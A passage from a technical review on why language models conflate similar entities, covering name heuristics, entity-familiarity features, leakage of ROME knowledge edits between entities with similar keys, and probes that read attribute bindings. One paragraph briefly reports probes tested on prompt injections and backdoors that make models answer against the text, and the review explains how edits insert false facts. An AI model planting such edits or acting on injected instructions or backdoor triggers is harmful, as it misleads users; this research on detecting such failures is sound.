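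The theory also predicts that frequency matters most for entities that seldom appear together in the training data. If two entities often appear in the same text, the model can learn which contexts belong to each. Accounts of Bukovsky's readings at Mayakovsky's statue could therefore help the model tell the two men apart, although the shared contexts could also strengthen the association between them.

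An entity can be too obscure for this kind of error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes wrong answers that draw on the model's associations with the subject from those that don't. In Llama 3 8B, association-driven errors arose mainly for popular subjects. For the least popular subjects, correct answers (5 per cent) and association-driven errors (1 per cent) were both rare. The risk may therefore be greatest for people about whom the model has learned something, but not enough.

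### Guessing from the look of a name

A model can also answer from the name alone, without recalling facts about that person or anyone else. Given "Astrid Lindgren was born in", it may produce "Sweden" because it has stored the author's birthplace or because the name looks Swedish. Similarly, a model might say that Vladimir Bukovsky and Vladimir Mayakovsky were both born in Russia because their names look Russian. That is correct for Bukovsky, but Mayakovsky was born in what is now Georgia.

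Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, developed a method called PrISM to separate these cases. It applies up to three tests to each prediction:

| Type of prediction | Is it a possible answer, such as a place? | Is it stable when the question is reworded? | Is it free of shortcuts, and has the model probably memorised the fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
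| Ordinary text, not a fact | No | – | – |
| Guess | Yes | No | – |
| Heuristic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exact recall | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A prediction counts as stable if it is among the model's three most likely answers for at least five wordings of the question, and as a guess if it appears for only one. The third test checks for three shortcuts. The answer may share words with the name, the name may be typical of a country, or the wording may favour one answer regardless of who the question is about, as when "was born in" leads to "London". The researchers used Wikipedia page views to estimate whether a model had memorised a fact.

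Clear examples of heuristics came from giving the models invented names, since a stable answer about someone who doesn't exist can't come from memory. The examples of exact recall included only answers that were stable, correct, free of known shortcuts and about well-known facts.

An accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these types. Saynova and colleagues examined the 1,209 statements behind the original causal-tracing results, all of which GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The model probably relied on a heuristic for 510 of them, and 365 were about facts too obscure for it to have memorised. A model that has never encountered most of the people in a test can still score well if it can guess the answers from their names. Its errors will then be on people whose names suggest the wrong answer, such as a Russian writer who died in England.

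The types also look different inside the model. In exact recall, restoring the middle MLP layers at the end of the name had a clear effect, as the standard account predicts. For guesses, the late layers at the last position mattered most. Blocking attention from the last position to the name cut the answer's probability by about 80 per cent for recall and 40 per cent for guesses, but had little effect for heuristics. The result for heuristics may partly reflect the answers that came from the question's wording, which don't depend on the name.

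When the researchers combined equal numbers of recalled facts, heuristics and guesses, the average again showed the pattern for recall, although two-thirds of the examples weren't recalled. So an average over correct answers can hide that many of them came from heuristics or guesses. The filters can show that a shortcut was available but not whether the model used it, and they miss some shortcuts entirely.

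Name heuristics and conflation may overlap more than this classification implies. Inoshita (2026), in *Who Does This Name Remind You of?*, asked GPT-4.1-mini to list famous people whose names matched or closely resembled a given person's, then used the most common nationality on the list as the prediction. This was right 81.7 per cent of the time across 99 countries, compared with 77.6 per cent for the best method that asked the model to infer nationality directly. Because the prompts told the model to recall namesakes, the result doesn't show that models do this internally. But it shows that borrowing facts from similarly named people can be a good strategy, so training could reinforce it.

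### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

A model that can tell when a name is unfamiliar could say "I don't know" instead of borrowing a fact, if it is able to give that answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found signals of this familiarity in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an internal vector down into a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. They called an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and unknown if it got them all wrong.

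Some features in the middle layers responded almost only to known entities and others almost only to unknown ones, whether the entity was a basketball player, film, city or song. The known-entity feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and the unknown-entity feature to "Michael Joordan". One extra letter was enough to change which feature responded, whereas the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B usually tolerated variant spellings.

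Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the smaller Gemma model decline nearly every question in a test about unfamiliar entities, and could make it decline a question about a famous player. It also reduced later heads' attention to the name, which would prevent them from extracting attributes. Strengthening the known-entity feature increased this attention and led the model to invent facts about a nonexistent player. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

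In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default. Features that represent being unable to answer are active from the start of a conversation, and features for familiar entities suppress them. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the name was unfamiliar, so nothing suppressed the "can't answer" features and the model replied that it couldn't find such a person. When they artificially activated the features for known entities, it named a sport apparently at random.

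The same mechanism can cause errors when a name is only half familiar. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. The features for known entities were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Recognising Karpathy's name had removed the refusal without supplying the fact, so the model gave a well-known paper from the same field. Something similar could happen with Bukovsky if a model recognises the name but has not learned where he died.

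Later work supports the existence of these signals but casts doubt on how much models use them. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) point out that Ferrando and colleagues' interventions were about twice as large as the whole residual-stream vector, far larger than any value that occurs naturally. On Gemma 2 2B, they reproduced the separation of known from unknown entities and the effect of strong interventions. Then they copied the feature's natural value from a question about an unknown entity into one about a known entity.

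If the feature accounted for the model's refusals, this intervention should have raised the refusal rate to the level for unknown entities, but it produced only a small fraction of that increase. The same test detected the effect of a separate direction for refusing instructions, so the method can find such effects. Che and Li also tested broader directions, calculated from the average difference between known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying in the value for an unknown entity had a strong effect, but removing it had a weak one. In Gemma, the pattern was reversed. Other parts of the model probably carry the same information. Anthropic's researchers also needed interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity.

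Strong interventions also work in other models. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that pushing the internal vectors for unknown and invented entities towards "familiar" cut the refusal rate from 72.6 per cent to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people it had no information about.

Familiarity is also a poor guide to what a model knows. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) studied the Bielik family of Polish models. Simple statistics of their internal activity separated familiar from unfamiliar names almost perfectly at every model size. Yet the number of familiar athletes about whom the models answered reliably rose with size from 0 to 19 out of 42. The models said they didn't know in only 2 of 2,520 answers, so the internal signal that a name was unfamiliar hardly affected what they said.

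*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that two recent commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, claimed to recognise a particular person behind 14 to 20 per cent of invented names, although they were over 97 per cent accurate on the gender and age of real public figures. The false claims don't show whether the models were confusing the invented name with a specific similar person. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that, when given an unfamiliar name, one group of models often declined to answer and another always wrote a confident biography, which could describe the wrong person.

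### When memory competes with the text

Frequency can also determine whether a model follows a stored fact or the text in its prompt. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) told 31 open models something false, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked them for the capital. Across 47,299 such prompts about 218 countries, the models gave the memorised capital 30 per cent of the time on average. They gave the memorised answer less often for company founders (7 per cent) and more often for official languages (58 per cent).

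Larger models tended to rely more on memory, partly because small models often had no memory to rely on. The GPT-2 models and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name the author of any book in the test, even without a conflicting statement.

17 of the 31 models gave the memorised capital more often for countries whose names are common in ordinary text. By analogy, if a novel moved a poet's death to Cambridge, such a model would be more likely to give the real place of death for Mayakovsky (Moscow) than for a minor poet. But the memorised fact and the text were always about the same entity, so the study doesn't test whether a model reading about Bukovsky might answer with a memorised fact about Mayakovsky.

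The frequency effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the study. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these models, trained on about 36 trillion tokens, may have learned even rare countries thoroughly, or that the researchers' word counts may not match the models' training data. A third possibility is that the two models relied on memory too rarely for frequency to make much difference. In a test of five wordings, they gave the memorised capital 0.0 and 2.1 per cent of the time when asked the standard question.

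The same two models had certainly retained the memorised answers, because they gave them about 95 per cent of the time when the question began "Of course, the capital of", despite the false statement just before it. Testing with that wording, or with one that splits the answers more evenly, would show whether the frequency effect has really vanished.

Other changes to the text also had large effects. Replacing the single false sentence with a fluent passage that supported it made all 31 models follow the text more often. Stating the false capital twice was enough to make the Pythia models follow the text in 85 to 97 per cent of cases, whatever their size.

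## Does a knowledge edit spread to the entities a model confuses?

Editing one entity also changes what the edited layer returns for entities with similar keys, by an amount researchers can calculate in advance. Nobody has shown that these are the entities the unedited model confuses. Two products overlap completely in the first layer of GPT-J, yet the model still names the right maker for each.

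### How ROME changes a memory

ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, W, as an associative memory and changes it so that one key returns a new value. Making French the native language of Mayakovsky takes three steps:

1. Run the model on his name after several random openings, record the neuron activations at the last token of the name, and average them. The average is his key, k.
2. Search for a vector v that makes the model answer "French" when v replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Vladimir Mayakovsky is a" close to the original.
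3. Change W so that k returns v, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The vector v − Wk is the change the edit has to make to Mayakovsky's value. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how the layer's keys usually vary. Multiplying by its inverse is the whitening correction, which discounts directions that most keys share. Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as required.

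### How much of the edit leaks

Multiplying W′ by another entity's key shows what the edit does to that entity. In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu and colleagues derive the result for an edit to entity i and any other entity j:

W′kⱼ = Wkⱼ + p(i,j) × (v − Wkᵢ)

p(i,j) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ

The coefficient p(i,j) is the share of an edit to i that also applies to j. If Mayakovsky is i, Bukovsky is j and p is 0.95, the edit moves Bukovsky's value 95 per cent as far as Mayakovsky's, in the same direction. If the two men had the same value before the edit, Bukovsky's ends up 95 per cent of the way to v. If their values differed, most of that difference remains.

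A leak of 95 per cent means that 95 per cent of the edit's effect reaches Bukovsky, not that the model has a 95 per cent chance of answering wrongly about him. Suppose "Russian" scores 4 points above "French" for both men, the edit raises "French" by 12 points relative to "Russian" for Mayakovsky, and later layers pass these changes on in proportion. "French" then leads by 8 points for Mayakovsky and, since 95 per cent of 12 is 11.4, by 7.4 for Bukovsky. In this invented case, any leak above a third would change Bukovsky's answer, so a strong edit can spread to entities whose keys are only moderately similar.

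Leakage also has a direction. If a and b are the whitened keys of the two men, then

p(Mayakovsky, Bukovsky) = a · b / |a|²

p(Bukovsky, Mayakovsky) = a · b / |b|²

Only the denominators differ, so more of an edit leaks towards the entity with the longer whitened key. Hu and colleagues measured both directions in the first MLP layer of four models:

| Model | Edit Mayakovsky: share reaching Bukovsky | Edit Bukovsky: share reaching Mayakovsky |
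|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| GPT-J | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The paper's main text gives p for the pair as above 0.95 in all four models, but it is slightly lower in some directions. The gap between the two directions in GPT-2 Small implies that Bukovsky's whitened key is about 6 per cent longer than Mayakovsky's. If the second entity's key were much longer than the edited entity's and pointed the same way, p could exceed 1, and the edit would move the second entity further than the edited one.

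Leaks also add up over many edits, so the total change to an entity's value is the sum of the separate leaks, each multiplied by the size of its edit. Hu and colleagues edited GPT-J repeatedly with ROME and found that its confidence in unrelated facts fell until the model could no longer recall them.

### Why the two Vladimirs overlap

Hu and colleagues calculated p for every pair among 128 facts, in 11 models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. Most values were close to zero. The few high ones often involved the same pairs in different models, and the researchers concluded that these pairs were closely related in meaning. Mayakovsky and Bukovsky, for example, are both native Russian speakers.

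The paper's list of the highest-scoring pairs suggests a simpler explanation. In GPT-J, seven pairs score 1.00 in both directions, and no other pair scores above 0.13. In each of these seven pairs, the two members end alike, and one pair is just the University of Washington in two differently worded prompts. The table shows some of the other six and some pairs that score much lower.

| Pair in GPT-J's first layer | Highest p | Related? | Shared ending |
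|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky | 1.00 | Yes | "ovsky" |
| Pierre Trabaud and Patrick Rambaud | 1.00 | Both French speakers | "baud" |
| Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 | 1.00 | Both operating systems, from rival companies | ".1" |
| Windows 2000 and Honda S2000 | 0.13 | No | "2000", but after a space in one and a letter in the other |
| Internet Explorer 5 and Microsoft Internet Explorer 6 | 0.07 or less | Successive versions of one product | None |

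The two versions of Internet Explorer overlap too little to appear among GPT-J's 20 highest scores, the lowest of which is 0.07. If related meaning produced the high scores, these two versions should overlap more than operating systems from Microsoft and Apple do.

GPT-J's design explains why a shared ending matters so much. In many models, attention runs first and the MLP layer receives its output, but GPT-J runs the two side by side. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, write out the MLP part of this parallel form, which for the first layer becomes

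m = W_out σ(W_in γ(h⁰))

Here h⁰ is the token's starting vector, γ is normalisation and σ is the non-linear function. The formula uses no information from earlier tokens. Hu and colleagues took each key at the last token of the name, so two names that end in the same token have the same key in GPT-J's first layer, and p is 1. This would explain the seven scores of 1.00 if the tokeniser ends "Mayakovsky" and "Bukovsky" with the same token, as the scores suggest.

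The Windows 2000 and Honda S2000 pair supports this reading. Both names end in "2000", but the tokeniser treats "2000" after a space and "2000" after a letter as different tokens, so they start from different vectors. The three GPT-2 models use the same tokeniser as GPT-J, which helps explain why the same pairs stand out in all four models. But GPT-2 runs attention before the MLP layer and adds position information, so names that share a last token have very similar keys rather than identical ones.

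Shared endings don't explain every high score in the smaller models. In GPT-2 Small, Windows 95 and Windows 2000 score 0.61. The products are related, but their names also share a first word, and attention can carry information about that word to the last token before the MLP layer runs. In GPT-2 Large, the pair is no longer in the top 20. The first-layer scores therefore mostly reflect tokens and are little evidence that a model has merged two people.

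It is not clear whether the Vladimirs still overlap in later layers. Hu and colleagues show those layers only as heat maps, without naming the pairs, and report that overlap generally increases with depth. That trend is an average over all pairs, and the overlap between these two could instead decrease as attention brings in the rest of their surnames.

Hu and colleagues also did not report running the edit that would give both men French as their native language; they predicted its result from p. If the two men's keys in GPT-J's first layer are identical, the edit is certain to change both values there equally. Bukovsky's answer would probably change to "French", but this is less certain because later layers still receive different information about the two men. If the token explanation is right, the same edit would also affect the composer Myaskovsky and everyone else whose name ends in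 that token, but would have little effect on Kirsanov, the fellow poet.

### Overlap in a layer that researchers edit

ROME normally changes a later layer, where the vector at the end of a name reflects more of the text before it. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied layer 5 of LLaMA-2, a usual site for ROME edits. They compared each subject's key with its key after each of three changes: rephrasing the name, shuffling the name's tokens, and adding 512 tokens of unrelated text before the prompt. They divided each similarity by the original key's similarity to itself, so the result is equivalent to p.

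Rephrasing or shuffling a name generally cut the similarity from 1 to below 0.4, and sometimes to the level of random keys. Adding unrelated text left it between 0.2 and 0.9. These changes also made ROME's edits less reliable. On LLaMA-2 7B, the edited model always gave the new answer with the original wording, but did so in about 90 per cent of cases after long unrelated text, 61 to 63 per cent with a rephrased name, and 13 to 14 per cent with a shuffled one. An edit that moves Slovenia to Antarctica may therefore fail when the prompt says "Republic of Slovenia".

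The rephrased names did better than their low similarity might suggest. One reason could be that Yan and colleagues found the edited values to be significantly longer than the original ones, so even a leak of less than 40 per cent could often change an answer.

To find different subjects with similar keys, the researchers then searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for the positions whose keys were closest to each subject's. For Michael Jordan, the closest was the word "Kobe" in a passage about career assists, evidently about Kobe Bryant. For the BMW Z3 it was a Toyota Celica, and for the American footballer Emmitt Smith it was a list of baseball pitchers.

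These matches can't come from a shared ending, so related meaning seems to bring keys closer together in this layer. But the search excluded text containing the subject's own tokens, which ruled out many names that share a fragment with the subject. The results don't show whether Mayakovsky's key would be closer to that of another poet, such as Kirsanov, or to that of someone with a similar surname.

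The Jordan result also doesn't show how much of an edit would reach Bryant. Its score of 3,898.8 is only the numerator of p, and it can't be converted into a percentage without Jordan's similarity to himself. Yan and colleagues argue that an edit to Jordan would affect Bryant, but they report no test of that edit. In their general test of side effects, ROME left about 96 per cent of related facts intact, but the test didn't single out the subjects with the closest keys, so it could miss a problem that affects only a few pairs.

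To fix the missed rephrasings, they trained a small add-on network to pull different names for the same subject towards the edited key. With ROME on LLaMA-2, success on rephrased names that the network had seen in training rose from 61 to 88 per cent, and the share of related facts left intact fell only from 96.1 to 94.6 per cent. With EMMET, another editing method, on Qwen2-7B, success rose from 71.5 to 92.9 per cent, but the share left intact fell from 92.5 to 76.4 per cent. A good key is hard to choose because making an edit reach every name for one entity can make it reach other entities too.

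### Several edits to one subject

The clearest experimental evidence that similar keys make edits interfere comes from editing the same subject twice. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) built a dataset of 4,503 subjects with an average of almost five facts each, and used it to compare six editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-2.

ROME, its successor MEMIT (which can insert many facts at once) and the related PMET all build their keys from the last token of the subject. These three methods did much worse when the edits all concerned one subject than when each concerned a different one. The first edit in a series was retained much less well when the last edit had the same subject. The other three methods showed little difference but were less effective overall.

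The ROME formula explains the interference. The key depends on the name but hardly on the relation, so a person's employer and citizenship have nearly the same key. If the first edit makes key k return v₁ and the second makes it return v₂, only v₂ remains, because a matrix can't return two different vectors for one key. The first fact survives only if v₂ also encodes it. If a method inserts both facts at once and minimises the total squared error, the best it can do is return the average of v₁ and v₂.

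Duan and colleagues checked this with pairs of MEMIT edits to GPT-J. When both edits had the same subject, the cosine similarity of their keys was close to 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed. The test did not vary how similar different people were to each other, so it doesn't show how much edits about two poets would interfere. But by the same formula, edits about two people whose keys coincided in the edited layer would interfere just as much as two edits about one person.

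An edit can even change other facts about the same subject. *SetKE* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Roman Empire, which extended over both Europe and Asia. An edit meant to replace Europe with Africa may also replace Asia, because both answers share the same subject and relation.

### Does similarity predict the side effects?

Researchers call the changes that an edit causes in other facts "ripple effects". Some are desirable. If an edit changes the president of the United States from Biden to Trump, the first lady should change too, but the capital should not.

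Baser and colleagues tested whether the unedited model's vectors predict which facts an edit will disturb. They collected 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects and recorded the residual stream at the end of each subject's name, at the last layer that causal tracing had identified as important. They scored each pair of facts by the cosine similarity of these vectors. This score differs from p, which uses the MLP layer's keys and whitens them.

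The researchers used five methods to edit GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, with 1,000 pairs of facts for each model. They edited one fact in each pair and measured the change in the other. The similarity score had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.85 with the change in the log probability of the second fact's original answer. Its correlation with the change in the model's output scores as a whole was 0.80 to 0.92, although for Llama 3 it was only 0.62 to 0.71 in a separate comparison of layers in the same paper. An older measure based on gradient similarity did considerably worse.

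These correlations are high, but the researchers chose the pairs to cover a wide range of side effects, which tends to give higher correlations than choosing pairs at random. They also describe the evidence as correlational. Their measurements don't show what replaced the original answer. If an edit to Mayakovsky lowers the probability of "Russian" for Bukovsky, the model may have moved towards "French", which would be a leak of Mayakovsky's new attribute, or towards any other language.

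The score is also too broad to pick out likely confusions by itself. Baser and colleagues treat facts with a similarity above 0.7 as prone to side effects. In GPT-J, the fact about where Audrey Hepburn died was above that level with 1,218 other facts, about 11 per cent of the collection, and GPT-J probably does not confuse Hepburn with the subjects of all of them.

In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the desirable side effects of editing from the harmful ones. They edited GPT-J with five methods. On average, 63 per cent of the facts that should have changed did, but 65 per cent of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong.

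The second figure seems to contradict the 96 per cent of related facts that survived in Yan and colleagues' test, but the results may differ because the tests checked different kinds of facts. Huang and colleagues checked other facts about the edited subject, such as the capital of the United States, whereas Yan and colleagues' related facts mainly concern different subjects. The models and datasets also differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Together, they are still consistent with edits doing most of their damage to the entity they target.

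Huang and colleagues then sorted the edits into three equal groups by how close the edited key was to the keys of neighbouring facts, and found different patterns for the two kinds of side effect:

| Closeness of keys | Facts that should change | Facts that should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Low to medium | More of them change correctly | More of them go wrong |
| Medium to high | Fewer may change correctly, if the facts need different new answers | Still more of them go wrong |

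The fall at high similarity makes sense for a linear memory. If two keys are close together but need to return very different values, the edited matrix has to stretch the small difference between the keys:

size of W′ ≥ |v₁ − v₂| / |k₁ − k₂|

Here the size of W′ is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. If two keys are 0.1 apart and their values are 1 apart, that size must be at least 10. If the keys are identical, no matrix can return both values. "Trump" as president and "Melania Trump" as first lady are related but different answers, so a method that let the first edit spread in full would get the second fact wrong.

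The grouping by closeness is also correlational, but another of the researchers' experiments comes closer to testing the cause. Their editing method limits the size of an edit more strictly when its key is close to the keys of facts that should stay the same. In Llama 3, removing this limit lowered two measures of how well those facts survived, from 72.4 to 56.1 and from 63.8 to 44.6, but had much less effect on the facts that should change. This supports the view that harmful side effects depend on both how similar the keys are and how large the edit is.

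### When an edit distorts many entities at once

The size of an edit can matter even for entities that have little to do with its target. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied this in a small transformer trained on facts about 2,048 invented entities. Each entity had a place in three different rings, and the facts stated which entities were one to four places away in either direction. After training, the model's internal vectors also formed rings, and the model could infer relations it had never seen stated directly.

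The researchers then used ROME to change one entity's neighbour to a different entity, between one and four places from the right one. To measure the distortion, they compared the distances between all pairs of entities' vectors before the edit, D, with the distances afterwards, D*:

R = ‖D* − D‖ / ‖D‖

When the new answer was one place from the old one, the distortion, R, averaged 1.8, and recall of facts the edit should have preserved fell by about 2 percentage points. At two places, R exceeded 20 and recall fell by about 67 points. At four places, R exceeded 27 and recall fell by about 75 points. In a separate set of edits that corrected the model's mistakes, R accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in lost accuracy.

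A similar pattern appeared in Llama 3 8B when the researchers edited facts about the order of the months. The further the new answers were from the right ones, the more the ring of months lost its shape, and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test. Each run used 36 edits, so the results don't show what a single edit would do.

The leak formula allows for this result, because the change to another entity is p multiplied by the size of the edit, so a large edit can disturb even entities with a small p. A list of the entities that changed after an edit could include many that the unedited model had clearly distinguished from the edited one. The edit might also create new confusions by moving some entities' vectors closer together, but Nishi and colleagues did not check whether the model's new errors were facts about neighbouring entities.

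### Is an edit a fair test of stored facts?

Leakage could reveal a model's existing confusions only if the edited layer played a real part in the facts involved. Researchers often chose that layer by causal tracing and then took a successful edit as confirmation. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that the layer where tracing locates a fact is a poor guide to where an edit works best. A successful edit in one layer also doesn't show that the layer was necessary, or that other layers would have worked less well.

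The choice of layer changes which entities appear similar. In the first layer of GPT-J, Mayakovsky's closest match is Bukovsky, probably because of a shared token. In layer 5 of LLaMA-2, Jordan's closest match is a passage about another basketball player. If edits work in several layers, each layer could give a different list of entities at risk, and a successful edit wouldn't show which list matters for the model's ordinary answers.

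A result from Baser and colleagues partly addresses this objection. They calculated their similarity score in every layer, and the score from the layer chosen by tracing predicted the side effects almost as well as the score from the best layer. The difference was less than one percentage point for each model and method. Tracing may therefore identify a good layer for measuring similarity even if it doesn't identify the best layer to edit. But the correlations levelled off around that layer, so neighbouring layers worked about as well. The result also concerns the effects of edits, not the model's original errors.

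A more basic objection is that edits are artificial. An edit forces a new value into one matrix in a single step, and that value is often much larger than anything the layer normally produces. Ordinary training makes many small updates across all the layers, and later updates can correct the side effects of earlier ones. A second ROME edit to the same subject can erase the first, even though language models learn many facts about a subject such as Mayakovsky in training without each new one erasing the last.

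Training also spreads changes differently from a ROME edit, because interference in training depends on the plain overlap of two keys, while the edit's spread depends on their whitened overlap. If the keys of all Russian writers share a strong common direction, a training step on Mayakovsky would affect all of them. A ROME edit would discount much of that direction if it is also common in the Wikipedia text used to estimate C. So even a perfect measurement of p would not show exactly how facts interfered while the model was learning them.

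### Comparing leaks with existing confusions

None of these studies measures how often the unedited model confuses two entities and compares that rate with how much an edit to one leaks to the other. *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) comes close in one respect, because it tests for confusion between entities in models that process both images and text. Its edits link an image to a different entity, and its tests check how the image's links to the old and new entities change. But the confusion it measures appears after an edit, and may be unrelated to any confusion that existed before.

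Hu and colleagues used only facts that all their unedited models completed correctly, so GPT-J gave Microsoft as the developer of Windows 8.1 and Apple as the developer of Mac OS X 10.1. Yet p between the two operating systems was 1.00 in GPT-J's first layer. Evidently, a model can answer correctly about two entities that overlap completely in one layer, though Hu and colleagues did not make this comparison themselves.

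This comparison can't show whether leakage is related to confusion in general, because Hu and colleagues kept only correct answers and so removed the errors needed to test this. A proper test would take pairs with a wide range of p in the layer normally edited, and check whether the unedited model swaps attributes more often in high-p pairs than in equally obscure low-p pairs. Running the edits on the same pairs would show whether p predicts leakage, the original confusion, or both.

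Such a test should measure the two directions separately. At least in the first layer, edits don't consistently leak more from the famous entity to the obscure one than the other way. If leakage reflected the tendency of famous entities to displace obscure ones, edits to Mayakovsky should reach Bukovsky more than the reverse. They do in GPT-2 Small (0.98 to 0.87), but they reach him less in GPT-2 Medium (0.95 to 0.97) and GPT-2 Large (0.94 to 0.95), and the two are equal in GPT-J.

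## Can probes predict which entities will be conflated?

Researchers can read from a model's internal vectors which person has which attribute, and they can flag some wrong answers. Neither ability lets them predict that a model will give Mayakovsky's facts to Bukovsky. For that, they would need a measure that uses the two men's vectors to show, before anyone asks the question, that the model is likely to confuse them. Angles between vectors predict some errors when a model has to combine two pieces of knowledge, but the overlap between entities listed in a text predicted almost nothing when researchers tested it.

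### Reading who has which attribute

An ordinary probe might show that a text mentions a nurse and a physicist without showing who has which job. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built probes that recover the pairing as well. Their texts describe two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. The method has two steps:

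1. Separate probes for names, countries, occupations and foods examine the vector at each token, in layer 20 of the 40 layers of Tulu 2 13B. Each possible value, such as "nurse", has its own direction. The probe picks the value whose direction best matches the vector, or none if every match falls below a threshold.
2. For each country, occupation or food, a binding score measures how strongly its vector is tied to the vector of each name. The method assigns the attribute to the name with the highest score.

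The binding score uses only a few directions, in which an entity and its own attribute have similar vectors. These directions encode the same kind of tag as the binding IDs that Feng and Steinhardt found earlier.

The researchers trained the probes on simple template sentences and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. They scored the results with the Jaccard index, which is the number of statements in both the probes' list and the correct list, divided by the number in either. If the probes swapped two people's jobs but got the other four statements right, the index would be 4/8, or 0.5. The probes' score was within 10 per cent of the score from asking the model directly.

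Feng and colleagues then looked at three situations in which the model's answers contradict the text: prompt injections (planted instructions that mislead the model), backdoors (bad behaviour that training has tied to a trigger) and gender bias. In all three, the probes' statements were more faithful to the text than the model's answers. A model can therefore pair people and attributes correctly and still answer wrongly. Similarly, the small models that Karim and colleagues tested contained right answers that they didn't use.

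A monitor could catch such an error by comparing the probes' pairing with the answer, but it couldn't predict the error from the pairing, because the pairing is right. Nearly tied binding scores might still be a warning sign, for instance if the red notebook scored 0.90 for Mayakovsky and 0.85 for Bukovsky. The method keeps only the highest score and discards the gap between the scores, which may predict confusion better.

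The probes also need a fixed list of names and attributes, and they infer the relation from the type of attribute. They would have trouble with a text that gives both a birthplace and a place of death for each poet, because both attributes are places. The grid that Dai and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B could help, because it represents relations as well as entities. In the middle layers, a linear regression with two to five components recovered the order of the entities and the relations almost perfectly.

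A probe can also fail because it is applied at the wrong token. In the lists of tasks used by Ravulapalli and Chadha, each entity comes before its task. A probe at the entity's token always identified the entity, but it identified the task only 1.7 to 5.4 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for guessing. Probes at the question identified the task 51 to 86 per cent of the time across five models. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* reports a similar limit for Llama 3.1 70B, whose vector at the final token did not contain the contents of all the boxes in a story.

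### Separating one attribute from another

Two people may be easy to confuse on one question and not on another, so a good prediction should use only the part of their vectors that matters for that question. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested how well various methods can find that part in Llama 2 7B. Its dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

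To test a candidate for "continent", they replaced that part of the vector at the end of "Paris" with the corresponding part for "Tokyo". The completion of "Paris is in the continent of" should then change from "Europe" to "Asia", while "People in Paris speak" should still lead to "French". The score averages the two requirements:

Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso)

Cause is how often the chosen attribute changes to the other entity's value, and Iso is how often the remaining attributes stay the same.

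The best method, which the researchers trained on both requirements at once, scored 60.1 per cent on new entities and 65.6 per cent on new wordings. A method that changed nothing would score about 50, because it would leave every other attribute intact. A linear probe trained to find and erase an attribute scored 48.8 and 50.9 per cent. So the part of the vector from which a probe can read an attribute often does not control that attribute alone.

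Some attributes were especially hard to separate. Whichever supervised method the researchers used, changing a city's country tended to change its language too, and latitude and longitude changed together, though language and continent could be separated. Separation was also better in deeper layers. For the "country" feature, Iso rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

This complicates any prediction about the two Vladimirs. If a measure of where people were born also picks up their language, it will make two Russian speakers look more alike in birthplace than they are. Huang and colleagues studied attributes of one entity at a time and kept only facts that the model got right. Their results can therefore improve a measure of similarity between people, but can't show whether it predicts conflation.

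### Flagging wrong answers

Many probes for factual errors try to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* tests whether they still work when the wrong answer comes from something the model associates with the subject. For example, if a model outputs Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, the error probably comes from a strong association between Obama and the city where he lived and worked. The model may just be generating a plausible city if it outputs Portland for the little-known Brenda Johnston.

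To separate the two kinds, the researchers blocked attention from the name's tokens and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Of 12,293 answers from Llama 3 8B, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were other errors.

The researchers then trained probes on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

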